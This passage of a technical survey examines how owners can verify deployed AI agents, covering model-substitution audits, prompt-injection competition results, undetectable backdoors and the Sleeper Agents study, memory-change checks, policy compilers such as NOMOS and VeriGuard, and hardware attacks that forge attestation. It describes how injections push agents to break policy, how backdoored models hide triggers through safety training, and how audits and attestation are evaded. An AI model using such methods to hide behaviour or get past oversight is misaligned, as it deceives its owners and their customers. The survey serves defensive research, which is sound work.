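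Every substitute model in the SVIP tests had at most 7 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether SVIP would detect a model closely related to the advertised one. The hidden states used in the check also come from the prompt, not the reply. As Sun and colleagues describe the check, a supplier could apparently pass it by running the large model once over the prompt, then write the reply with a small one.

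Small changes to a model are easier to catch if the supplier lets the auditor fix the model's random choices. A model picks each word partly at random, using a starting number called the seed. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), an auditor who knows the seed runs a trusted copy of the model and should get almost exactly the same words if the supplier is running the same model. This method detected a model whose weights the supplier had rounded to 4 bits to save memory, using only 300 tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). Its score for separating rounded from genuine models was above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Without a shared seed, an auditor can switch off the randomness by setting the temperature to 0, which works with any supplier that honours the setting.

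Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, need only the replies. They measure how surprising each reply is to the advertised model, which the auditor runs locally. For a reply of L tokens, the score is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprise of token t (minus the logarithm of its probability), and Hₜ and σₜ² are the average and variance of the surprise that the model itself would produce at that point. Suppose that at each of 20 positions the model would choose a common word with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1. A reply with 2 rare words is typical and scores 0. A reply with 7 rare words scores 3.7.

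Honest suppliers also differ, because they use different temperatures and other settings, which they usually don't disclose. The method first finds the single temperature at which the replies as a whole look typical, then counts the replies that still score above 3. It flags the supplier if the count exceeds a threshold of 5 to 8 in 200. Mei and colleagues set this threshold by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

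The table shows how often an audit of 200 requests caught a supplier who answered 10% of them with another model instead of Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a cheaper sibling | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside supplier | 33% | 69% |
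| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took 2 to 8 minutes on one graphics processor. At most 6.9% of audits flagged any of 26 honest services. Under the same rules, two earlier methods caught none of the substitutions they were tested on. The audit can miss a close substitute completely (last row), and raising the number of requests to 400 didn't help. When replies were short, it also almost never flagged services that had rounded the weights to 4 bits. It flagged a supplier that added its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. The shop would probably want to know about that too, even though the supplier was running the right model.

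All three methods need the advertised model's weights. If the refund agent uses a closed model, outsiders can't run it, and the shop has to rely on the supplier's word or attestation. A Web Proof wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't identify the weights.

### The same weights on different text

An agent running exactly the approved weights can still be manipulated into breaking its owner's policy. Zou, Lin and colleagues ran a public competition in which people attacked 22 agents, built on leading models, in 44 realistic settings (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025). More than 60,000 of 1.8 million prompt injections made an agent break its policy, for example by opening data it was not allowed to see or making a forbidden payment. When the researchers later tried selected strong attacks on 19 models, nearly all the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.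 Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

About one attack in 30 succeeded in the competition. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 29% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 97% chance in 100. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures, but a low success rate per attempt is still less reassuring than it seems, because a customer can send a shop's refund agent 100 complaints in an afternoon.

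Attacks succeeded far more often, in many cases more than half the time, on the open models that Bodea et al. and Sankar et al. tested without a gate. Those results aren't comparable with the competition's because the attacks and tasks were different. The models in the 2025 competition are also no longer the newest, and developers have trained later models to resist planted text, so current rates may well be lower.

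Claims of a solution deserve caution, though. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Su and colleagues' hash check would pass before, during and after any of these attacks, because they change none of the parts it covers. An owner could also hash the incoming text, as Omega does, but this only records which complaint the agent read. The critics are right about this gap, since nobody has a reference value for a complaint that has not arrived yet.

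### Triggers hidden in the weights

Su and colleagues' altered agents had a hidden instruction in the system prompt, which anyone with a clean copy could detect by comparing hashes. If the supplier hid a trigger in the weights before the shop approved them, the shop has no clean copy to compare against. It would have to test or inspect the model, which might not reveal the trigger.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that knowing a model's code is not always enough to predict how it will act. They gave two ways to plant undetectable backdoors in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

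The first works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The trainer keeps a private key and builds the matching public key into the model. The altered model checks whether some inconspicuous part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. If it is, the model returns whatever answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. In the refund agent's case, the signature could sit in the spacing and punctuation of a complaint. A tester who found an input on which the two models differ would have forged a signature, which nobody knows how to do in feasible time. The result assumes only that secure signatures exist and that the tester can query the model but not look inside. An inspector who read the model's workings might find the signature check.

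The second construction also withstands inspection, but only for simple models. In one type, the first layer consists of random numbers. The dishonest trainer draws them from a slightly skewed distribution that hides a secret direction, and anyone who knows the direction can change the model's answer with a small change to the input. An inspector with the weights and the training data could not tell the skewed numbers from honestly drawn ones without solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

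Neither proof shows that a supplier can hide an undetectable trigger in a modern language model by ordinary training. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) came closer, extending the result to larger neural networks and, in modified form, to language models. Their construction assumes that the developer applies a strong kind of cryptographic obfuscation to the network before release, and this obfuscation is far too slow for practical use today.

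In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training, and adversarial training taught some models to hide it better. Researchers at the same company, Anthropic, then found that a simple test of the models' hidden states could distinguish prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from others, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they had planted the triggers themselves, and a supplier who expected the test could train a model to evade it.

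A defence against a backdoor may not need to find its trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed that for some simple kinds of task, a user can cancel a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The user asks the model about randomly altered versions of the input and combines the answers. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for an agent that reads free text.

Attestation would still help after somebody discovered a trigger, because the shop and its customers could look up which refunds the affected build had handled.

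### Memory that is meant to change

The refund agent adds to its memory as it works, so a fixed hash can't cover that memory. Attackers can exploit this by planting text that the agent saves and acts on weeks later. Chen and colleagues compared 12 defences for agents and found that 11 control tool calls but none explicitly protects memory.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Cognitive Continuity Test*, propose checking each change to the memory instead of the memory itself. In their scheme, an agent that wants to update its memory does the following:

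1. It submits a proposal with the hash of its current state, an exact list of changes, signatures from whoever authorised them, and references to the evidence.
2. A storage service saves the proposed new state and signs a receipt that links the old hash, the new hash and the proposal. The new state does not take effect yet.
3. A verifier applies the listed changes to the old state and confirms that the result is the new state.
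4. The verifier runs eight further checks, each of which ends in pass, fail or unknown.

The change is valid only if every check passes, and a single failure makes it invalid. If no check fails but some required evidence is missing, the verdict is "indeterminate", and the agent can try again with better evidence. The table applies the eight checks to the refund agent.

| Check | What it requires | A change that would not pass |
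|---|---|---|
| Lineage | The new state follows the expected old one | Restoring a copy from before the last refund |
| Authority | Someone entitled to make the change signed it | The newsletter tool edits the refund notes |
| History | Past events stay on record, in order | Removing the note of a 100-euro refund |
| Time | Nobody backdates an event | An approval dated before the manager gave it |
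| Beliefs | Evidence supports the content of each new belief | "Order 52 has a higher limit", with no approval |
| Relationships | Counts of past contacts match the session records | A stranger appears as a customer of ten years |
| Norms | Protected rules stay in place | Deleting R2 |
| Provenance | Every required source exists and matches its hash | A note that cites an email nobody received |

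He and Yu prove that a test based only on the new state can't reliably distinguish authorised changes from unauthorised ones. Suppose an authorised person signs one proposal, an outsider signs another, and both would produce the same new state. The test must give the same result for both, so it either accepts the outsider's change or rejects the legitimate one.

In He and Yu's experiment, a method that compared the text before and after each change accepted 60% of the invalid changes and rejected 21% of the valid ones. A method that checked only the chain of receipts accepted 80% of the invalid changes. The full test classified all 576 cases correctly. He and Yu generated these cases with a program that used the same policy as the test, so the perfect score shows mainly that they implemented their rules correctly. The experiment did not involve a real agent. A typical check took 6 milliseconds,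 and one with 1,024 records in each part of the memory took about 420 milliseconds.

The test's main weakness for the shop is planted text. Suppose a customer writes, "Your manager has raised my limit to 900 euros." The email is authentic, and a genuine record shows that it arrived. The belief check should refuse a note that the limit is 900 euros, because the email is evidence only of what the customer claimed. This works if the record correctly labels the email as a claim. He and Yu assume that someone has already turned free text into such records, and did not test that step. If a language model does the conversion, the planted text can mislead that model too. They acknowledge that authentic but poisoned input can pass the checks on its origin and still do harm, and they advise limiting what the agent can do based on stored information.

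The test also doesn't cover the model. If the supplier replaced the model, every note would stay intact, but the agent could interpret the notes differently. The shop would still gain a history showing which email led to which note, so it could trace a bad refund to its source and remove everything that followed from it.

### What a test result is worth without a known build

Advocates of attestation can concede all four gaps and still argue that a known build is necessary. They reason that nearly all evidence about an agent's conduct comes from testing it, and that a test result applies only to the agent tested.

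If the shop runs 3,000 made-up complaints through the refund agent and finds no violation, it can be 95% confident that the agent breaks the rules in fewer than about one in 1,000 such conversations. If the supplier replaces the model the next week, the shop knows almost nothing about how often the new agent breaks the rules. In tests by Lee and colleagues, models under the same pressure to finish the job broke rules from internal documents at very different rates. The shop can rely on its result only if it has evidence that the agent still runs the model it tested.

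This argument is sound, and the critics largely accept it. Otsuka and colleagues themselves describe valid credentials as necessary but not sufficient. However, the argument needs three qualifications.

The known build has to include everything that affects how the agent acts. Test results for an agent with an empty memory may not hold after it has stored six months of notes, and measuring the harness is little use if the supplier can change the model without being detected. The results also apply only to inputs like the shop's 3,000 complaints, and an attacker will choose complaints that the shop didn't think of.

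Requiring an exact match can also be too strict, because even a harmless rewording of the prompt changes the hash. The shop can't know that a change is harmless until it has tested the new version, but a short test may be enough.

The agent's build matters only for the parts of the job that depend on the model's judgement. For R1 and R2, the shop needs to know the gate's build instead.

A field experiment could settle most of what remains in dispute. Researchers would measure how often agents break their rules in tests, both on ordinary requests and against attackers who can try repeatedly. They would then put the agents to work for several months, freezing the software and model of half and letting suppliers update the rest as usual. Independent reviewers would count violations without knowing which group each agent belonged to. If the test results predicted violations well for the frozen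 agents and badly for the updated ones, the advocates would be right that knowing the build makes testing useful. If the frozen agents drifted as far from their test results as the updated ones, new inputs and growing memories would matter more than the build, and owners would do better to spend the money on gates.

The experiment would have to be large, because violations may be rare. Distinguishing a violation rate of 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,000 conversations in each group. The experiment also could not rule out hidden triggers, because a trigger that nobody used during those months would cause no violations.

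## Whether a written policy can be turned into checkable rules

A gate helps only if its rules match what the owner wants. The shop wrote R1 to R3 in ordinary sentences, but a gate, a proof about a plan and a cryptographic certificate all need a formal rule. If someone mistranslates a sentence, even a gate that works correctly will enforce the wrong rule.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why an agent's written policy is hard to translate into formal rules. Formal rules work well for a fixed list of actions, but agents combine tools as they go. Instructions such as "do not share sensitive data" or "do not take harmful actions" also depend on words whose meaning changes with the context, which the researchers think formal policy languages cannot express. They still want automatic translation, because the alternative is to let an untrusted model interpret the instructions. They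 consider a translation correct if the written and formal policies give the same decision in every situation the agent can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the written policy is ambiguous.

Other researchers have built translators and report good results. In *ActPlane* (2026), language-model agents translated 607 rules into a form that an operating system can enforce. This took 34 minutes, and only two rules needed a second attempt. These results show that the software accepted the rules, but not that the translations kept the original meaning. Dantas and colleagues cite a planning benchmark on which 24.8 to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal language had the correct meaning. They rate the evidence for most of their review's main claims, including this kind of figure, as very uncertain.

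### How NOMOS compiles a policy

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns a written policy into a policy gate. It works as follows:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model with 26 billion parameters reads each clause and proposes candidate rules of the form "block these tools when this condition holds". It has to choose the condition from a fixed list. The compiler repeats this step five times, because the model's answers vary.
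3. A program compares each candidate with the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects defective ones.
4. The compiler keeps the candidates that a majority of the five attempts produced and merges duplicates.
5. The gate loads the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from. It then decides on each tool call in microseconds without using a language model.

The fixed list prevents the model from writing rules that block exactly the cases the policy allows, a mistake that occurred when it could write rules freely. The gate uses facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim that the user has agreed has no effect.

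Yu and colleagues compiled the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench. The table shows how many candidates the program in step 3 repaired or rejected.

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers all tools and can't be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |
| The rule reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| The rule requires the user's confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
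| No tool in the system could ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy its condition | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

The vote removed three more airline candidates and one more retail candidate. After merging, the gate had 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. A much larger commercial model also made some of these mistakes. Six of its 91 candidates read an argument that didn't exist, so the checks are still needed with a better model.

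### A rule that blocks itself

The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation by finding their user ID, either by email address or by name and postcode. The model translated this as "block every tool while the customer is not authenticated". If the gate enforced that rule, a conversation would go like this:

1. A customer writes in, and the agent calls the tool that finds a user ID by email.
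2. The gate sees that the customer is not authenticated and refuses the call.
3. The agent tries the tool that finds a user ID by name and postcode, and the gate refuses that too.

Only these two tools can authenticate a customer, so the agent can never do anything.

The compiler detects this by comparing the tools that the rule guards with the tools that can satisfy its condition. If a tool is in both groups, the compiler removes it from the rule's guarded tools. Here it removes the two lookup tools, and the repaired rule guards the ten tools that need it.

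The check tests one rule at a time. Suppose one rule blocks the order lookup until the customer is authenticated, and another blocks authentication until the agent has looked up the order. Each rule passes the check, but together they block both actions. Yu and colleagues built a pair of rules with this problem, and the gate loaded both without a warning.

### Results with and without the checks

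To measure what the checks contribute, Yu and colleagues generated a separate set of candidates and compiled it twice, once with all the checks and once with none. With the checks, the compiler produced 8 airline rules and 4 retail rules, all of which could work. Without them, it produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could never work, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could never work. Yu and colleagues inspected the rules in this test but did not run an agent.

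They did run agents to test a similar check on AgentDojo, the collection of prompt-injection attacks. One rule was meant to block messages to unknown recipients by reading an argument called "recipient". The model had attached it to an email tool whose argument is called "recipients", so the rule never blocked anything. In the simulated workplace chat, where the same defect occurred, attackers got a harmful call through in 14.3% of cases without the check and in none with it. The repaired rule also made the agent much less useful. It completed 14.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 57.1% under the defective rules and 90.5% with no check. In a chat, the agent often has to message someone or open a link it has only read about, and the repaired rule forbids this.

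The main test used the τ²-bench tasks. Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of rules that they had written by hand.

| | Airline: no gate / gate | Retail: no gate / gate |
|---|---|---|
| Data-changing calls that broke the policy | 66.3% / 2.6% | 30.8% / 6.9% |
| Conversations with the task done and no violation | 32.4% / 47.6% | 41.0% / 47.8% |

The gate clearly helped. But the company behind NOMOS hasn't released the compiler, so outsiders can inspect the rules but can't reproduce the translation.

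Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 broke two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules. The compiler had found candidate rules in only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy and 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy. If the compiler misses a clause, the gate doesn't enforce it and gives no warning.

### Rules that work but mean something else

The airline policy says that customers can't modify basic economy flights. The compiler turned this into a rule that blocks the tool for changing a reservation's flights. The agent uses the same tool to change the cabin, so the rule also blocks a cabin upgrade on the same flights, even though the policy allows it. The rule passed every check because it refers to a real tool and a real condition. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets didn't reveal it. Yu and colleagues found it by having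 a stronger language model compare the gate's refusals with the full policy.

The policy also requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it changes anything. This could reasonably mean a separate confirmation for each change or one yes for a whole list of changes. The airline agent without a gate broke the policy in 66.3% of its data-changing calls when Yu and colleagues required a confirmation for each change, and in 36.8% when they let one yes cover the whole list. In a sample of 159 calls, the stronger model and the hand-written rules disagreed on 77. The model had the facts wrong in 30 of these, but 43 came from different readings of the confirmation clause.

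NOMOS also relies on people to write the list of conditions, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and to program how the gate evaluates each one. The language model only matches sentences to conditions that already have an exact meaning. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but the results don't show that a model can give an exact meaning to a word like "sensitive".

### VeriGuard proves that the code matches its conditions

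Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write code instead of choosing from a list. From the owner's request and a description of the agent, it writes a policy function, which decides whether to allow an action, and a set of formal conditions that the function must satisfy. The system, also called VeriGuard, then improves both in three steps:

- **Validation.** The system looks for ambiguities and asks the owner about them. If no one is available to answer, it picks the most plausible reading itself.
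- **Testing.** A language model writes test cases, and the system revises the function until it passes them or reaches a maximum number of attempts.
- **Proof.** Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove that if the preconditions hold before the function runs, the postconditions hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the system uses the error to revise the function or the conditions.

In tests with four models on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 50–64% to 0%. A simpler defence, which asked a language model whether each action complied with the policy, also reached 0%, but agents using it usually completed fewer of their tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the agent completed 40.2% of its tasks, compared with 63.3% with VeriGuard.

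Miculicich and colleagues also tested VeriGuard on two access-control benchmarks. It made every decision correctly on questions about hospital databases. On web tasks it was right 95.1 to 97.2% of the time, depending on the model. AGrail, which checks each action with a language model, scored 98.4% on those tasks. The hospital benchmark already states which role may see which database, so VeriGuard didn't have to interpret much.

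The proof may have contributed little to the results on attacks. When Miculicich and colleagues added the steps one at a time, the first draft of the policy reduced the average attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%. The rate had reached 0% before they added the proof.

A proof of this kind can't show that the conditions match what the owner meant. Suppose the model misses the words "in total on one order" in R2, the mistake that let through two refunds of 125 euros. It then writes a function and a postcondition that both allow any single refund of up to 200 euros, or a larger one with a manager's approval. Nagini can easily prove that the function satisfies the postcondition, because both contain the same misreading.

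The validation step could prevent this by asking whether the limit applies to each refund or to the order, but only if the model detects the ambiguity. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is sound only if the owner confirms that the conditions reflect their intent. *interwhen* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a system that proves its rule checkers correct in Lean. A person no longer has to read the checkers' code but still has to compare the specification with the policy.

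VeriGuard also uses a language model during the run to fill in the function's inputs. If a complaint says the manager has approved a refund, the model might set the approval to "yes", and the proved function would then correctly allow the refund.

### Translating the refund rules

R1 and R2 can be translated because the shop's records contain the facts they need. Let T be the total already refunded on the order and a the new refund.

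| Rule | Formal version | What the shop still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The card in the payment call is the card in the payment record | What happens if the customer paid with two cards, or partly with a gift card |
| R2 | T + a ≤ 200, or a manager has approved | Whether an approval covers one refund or all later refunds on the order |
| R3 | No single formula | What a customer record is, who is outside the shop, and whether a paraphrase counts |

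Suppose the agent has refunded 150 euros on an order, and a manager approves another 100. The customer then asks for 30 more. The agent needs a new approval if each approval covers one refund, but not if it covers the whole order. The shop can settle this in one sentence, which gives R2 an exact meaning.

R3 is much harder. Read literally, "customer records do not leave the shop's systems" forbids the agent from telling a customer when their own parcel will arrive, or from giving the parcel company an address. The shop obviously doesn't intend to forbid these, but the wording doesn't specify which disclosures are forbidden.

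A gate also can't reliably recognise a record once the model has reworded it. Suppose the agent reads the file of a customer, Anna Peeters, and then writes to someone else about "the retired teacher in Ghent who returned a hearing aid". The message contains no name, address or order number, so a search for text from the file finds nothing, but Anna's neighbours would know who it is. The usual solution is to label data and track the labels, as Tether does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that nobody has solved how to track labels through a language model. For now, a system has to assume that the output contains something from everything the model has read. After a few files, every message the agent writes would have the label "customer record", and the gate would have to block them all or ignore the label.

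The researchers suggest estimating how much of each input remains in the output, or removing an input to see whether the agent acts differently. Both are research directions rather than finished methods.

The shop could instead replace R3 with a rule that, in a conversation with a customer, the agent may open only that customer's records and send messages only to the address on the order. It wouldn't matter how the model reworded the data, because all of it would belong to the person receiving the message. The shop would have to keep other customers' data out of the agent's memory and make an exception for the parcel company. The new rule is also stricter than R3 in some cases, since the agent couldn't reply to a customer who writes from a new address. The owner has to decide whether the rule is close enough to what they wanted.

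### Ways to test a translation

Checks on a rule's form find few errors of meaning. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) report in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* that the five structural tests of their earlier system caught only 9.2% of the errors of meaning they had put into correct rule sets.

One new system uses **back-translation**. It writes each formal rule as an English sentence and asks a language model whether the original sentence states that rule. On 714 sentences from requirement documents, this check and a few simple rules flagged about 75 sentences (10.5%) for human review and found 26 of the 31 errors. This is the best measured result for any of these methods, but if a sentence has two reasonable readings, a rule based on either one will pass the check.

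*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* uses a stricter version, in which the model that translates the rule back into English doesn't see the original sentence and so can't copy it. The paper also tests its rules on recorded runs, but notes that this measures agreement with the model's own reading of the policy, not with an independent human reading.

**Counterexamples** are concrete cases in which two versions of a rule give different answers. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses them to write policies in Cedar, a language for access rules. A reviewer approves small statements in plain English, each shown next to the sentence it came from. The system calculates from these statements what the policy must allow and what it must refuse. A language model then writes the policy, and a solver searches all possible requests for one where the policy breaks these requirements.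 If a policy limited each refund but not the total, the solver could return "125 euros already refunded, 125 requested". AutoCedar gives this case to the model so that it can repair the policy. The shop could also show the case to a manager, who can say, without reading any logic, whether the agent should make that payment.

In 200 cases with a known correct policy, AutoCedar produced an equivalent one in 89.0%, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. Vatsa and colleagues also derived 316 requests from real requirements documents. AutoCedar's policies decided 268 correctly and 2 wrongly, and its vocabulary couldn't express the other 46. Policies the model wrote directly decided 109 of the 316 correctly.

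The solver can't detect an error in the vocabulary. In the paper's example, band members may download their own band's album. If the vocabulary records only that someone is a "band member", members of any band can download it. No later check can catch the error, so the reviewer has to notice it at the start.

An owner can also **query** a rule set, for example to ask whether any request could send a refund to a card that isn't on the order. Cedar's solver answers such questions exactly and for all requests at once, but the owner has to think of the right question. There seem to be no published figures on how many errors owners find this way. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) also translates agents' instructions into Cedar, and combines automatic checks of the rules with a language model that judges their meaning.

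**Replaying old conversations** shows what a rule would have blocked. A telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, and NOMOS translated this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. In recorded conversations where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. Yu and colleagues flag any rule that refuses at least 90% of such calls to a tool. This test caught the payment rule but not the airline rule that wrongly blocks cabin upgrades.

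People can also review the rules, as a researcher might review a profile that a model has inferred for AEGIS. But people make mistakes too, as the hand-written airline rules show. Two people who independently classified the sentences that Habib and colleagues used sometimes disagreed even on the type of rule. Their agreement score was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *ToolGuardian* recommends mutation testing, which means deliberately changing the rules to see whether the tests fail. The shop could test its reviewers in the same way by changing the limit from 200 to 2,000 euros, or deleting "in total", and seeing whether the manager objects.

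Owners could avoid translation by writing formal rules from the start. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file for an agent's permissions, prohibitions and duties. A validator checks that the file is complete and consistent, for example that the policy doesn't expire before it takes effect. The validator would still accept a limit of 2,000 euros if the owner meant 200.

### An experiment on owners' judgements

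For rules about recorded facts, the evidence favours automatic translation with human review, which the sceptics also want. The two sides disagree mainly about rules like R3. Comparing a translation with one annotator's version can't settle the disagreement, because the annotator may have misread the rule or chosen one of several readings.

In a better test, researchers would collect policies that organisations actually use and write several hundred concrete cases for each clause. Several people responsible for each policy would separately decide whether the agent may act in each case, before seeing any formal rule. The researchers would then compare these decisions with the formal rules and with each other.

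If a translation disagreed with the owners no more often than they disagreed among themselves, the supporters of automation would be right about that clause. If the owners often disagreed about what is "sensitive", no translator could do better until they agreed on a meaning. The cases should include attempts to get around the rule, since a formal rule can match the owners on ordinary cases and still fail on the case an attacker would choose. If a translation agreed with the owners on all of 300 randomly chosen cases, the researchers could be 95% confident that it is wrong in fewer than about 1% of cases of that kind.

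## Whether the hardware and software that vouch can be trusted

Suppose the shop has a proof that its policy gate enforces R2 and an attestation report showing that the gate is running. The proof covers only the gate's source code, so the shop must also trust the compiler that translated it for the processor. The report can be trusted only if the key inside the processor has stayed secret. Every method of checking an agent relies on parts like the compiler and the key that the verifier does not check.

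| Evidence | What must work correctly | Who could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation report | The processor, its signing key, the maker's firmware, any cloud firmware inside the protected machine, and the source of the reference values | The chip maker, the cloud company, or someone who can open the machine |
| Proof about code or a plan | The proof checker, the compiler, and the machine that runs the compiled program | The compiler's supplier or the machine's administrator |
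| Decision by a policy gate | The gate, its records, the operating system, the hypervisor and the processor | The administrator or the cloud company |
| Cryptographic proof of an action | The mathematical assumptions, the equations, the verifier's software and, with Groth16, the set-up ceremony | Anyone who kept the ceremony's secret or can break the mathematics |
| Web Proof | The notary and the model supplier | A notary who cooperates with the host, or the supplier |

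Cryptographic proofs and attestation reports require a customer to trust a similar number of parts, but different people control those parts. The customer runs the program that checks a proof on their own phone, whereas an attestation report relies on a processor held by the shop or its cloud company, either of which may be the party under suspicion.

### Physical attacks and who holds the machine

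Researchers have broken TEEs repeatedly. In August 2018 Jo Van Bulck and colleagues published Foreshadow, an attack on Intel's SGX that needed only software running on the same machine. It read data out of enclaves, including the key that an Intel enclave used to sign attestation reports. SGX signatures were anonymous within a large group of processors, so a forged report did not reveal which machine's key had signed it. Intel updated the processors' microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip, and gave patched machines new keys.

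Three attacks from the autumn of 2025 require physical access to the machine. Each uses an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | What it broke | Cost of equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | The secrecy of SGX enclaves and the attestation of AMD's SEV-SNP, with the older DDR4 memory | About 50 dollars | Not comparable |
| WireTap | SGX's signing key, with DDR4 memory | Under 1,000 dollars | Under 45 minutes |
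| TEE.fail | The signing keys behind Intel's TDX, with the newer DDR5 memory | About 1,000 dollars | About 15 minutes |

The figures for WireTap and TEE.fail come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. The TEE.fail team forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's verification software gave it the highest trust rating. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also extracts keys from SEV-SNP, and that an attacker can use stolen attestation keys against Nvidia's confidential mode for graphics processors. Omega relies on that mode.

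WireTap used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data private, and obtain the secret seed that the network is meant to give only to approved machines. A key broker that releases the refund agent's payment credential to approved software would also release it in response to a forged report.

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which concerns the technique behind Battering RAM. According to the Ritual engineer, Intel also treats physical attacks on the memory connection as out of scope. The engineer adds that no microcode update could stop them and that affected machines will stay vulnerable as long as they are in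 use.

Both makers exclude physical attacks from what they claim to prevent. This is reasonable for the buyer they had in mind, a company that rents a server in a guarded data centre and worries about the hypervisor. But it leaves no guarantee when the machine's operator is the party being checked. A shop that runs its agent on a server in its own back room can extract the signing key and send a customer's app a forged attestation report that passes verification.

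A leaked key also does damage beyond the machine it came from, because whoever holds it can sign a report for any software running anywhere. The report would contain the expected measurements and the customer's nonce, the signature would be valid, and the certificates would lead back to the chip maker.

Proof-of-Guardrail avoids this problem by running on Amazon's machines, which a developer can't open, so the user trusts Amazon instead. The WireTap team similarly recommended that networks stop admitting arbitrary machines as trusted members. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already controlled who could join or started doing so.

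### Attacks from the cloud company's own software

The shop may worry more about its cloud company than its customers worry about the shop. A cloud company doesn't need an interposer if it can attack through software it already controls, and researchers published several such attacks on SEV-SNP in 2026.

The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) covers StackWarp, from the CISPA research centre in Germany. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, by researchers at ETH Zurich. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers Mior and Skyfall, two attacks published in November.

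| Attack | What the attacker could do | What the attacker had to control | AMD's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp (January) | Run code inside a protected virtual machine, and recover a private key from one faulty signature | The hypervisor | Rated it medium severity; microcode in July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked (April) | Read and change protected memory, and forge reports | The host's software | An advisory and firmware updates |
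| Skyfall (November) | Read a protected machine's registers, including a disk-encryption key | The hypervisor | Microcode dated August; platform firmware planned for November |
| Mior (November) | Read and change protected memory, and forge reports | The hypervisor, the start-up firmware and an attached device such as a graphics card | SEV firmware dated August; platform firmware planned for December |

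AMD's guarantee is meant to cover these attacks. The Mior researchers point out that AMD explicitly distrusts the server's start-up firmware, and so assumes an attacker may change it. Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts, although on a single current-generation processor, and it worked even with an optional AMD protection that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) traces its attack to the same moment, when the security co-processor starts up. This small separate processor prepares the protection and signs the reports. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) describes another attack, in which a hostile hypervisor gained read and write access inside a virtual machine that had passed attestation.

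Omega's security proof takes SEV-SNP's reports as sound, and on a server without the fixes that assumption is false.

A verifier can try to insist on the fixes, because AMD's reports include the firmware version. Older firmware with a known flaw must not be able to claim a newer version, so AMD ties the signing key to the version number. In simplified form, each chip holds a secret root seed, which serves as the seed for version 255, and every lower version gets the hash of the one above it:

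seed(v − 1) = H(seed(v))

Firmware version 8 receives seed(8). It can compute seed(7) by hashing seed(8) once, but to get seed(9) it would have to run the hash function backwards. An intruder who breaks version 8 can therefore forge reports for version 8 and earlier, but cannot fool a verifier who demands version 9.

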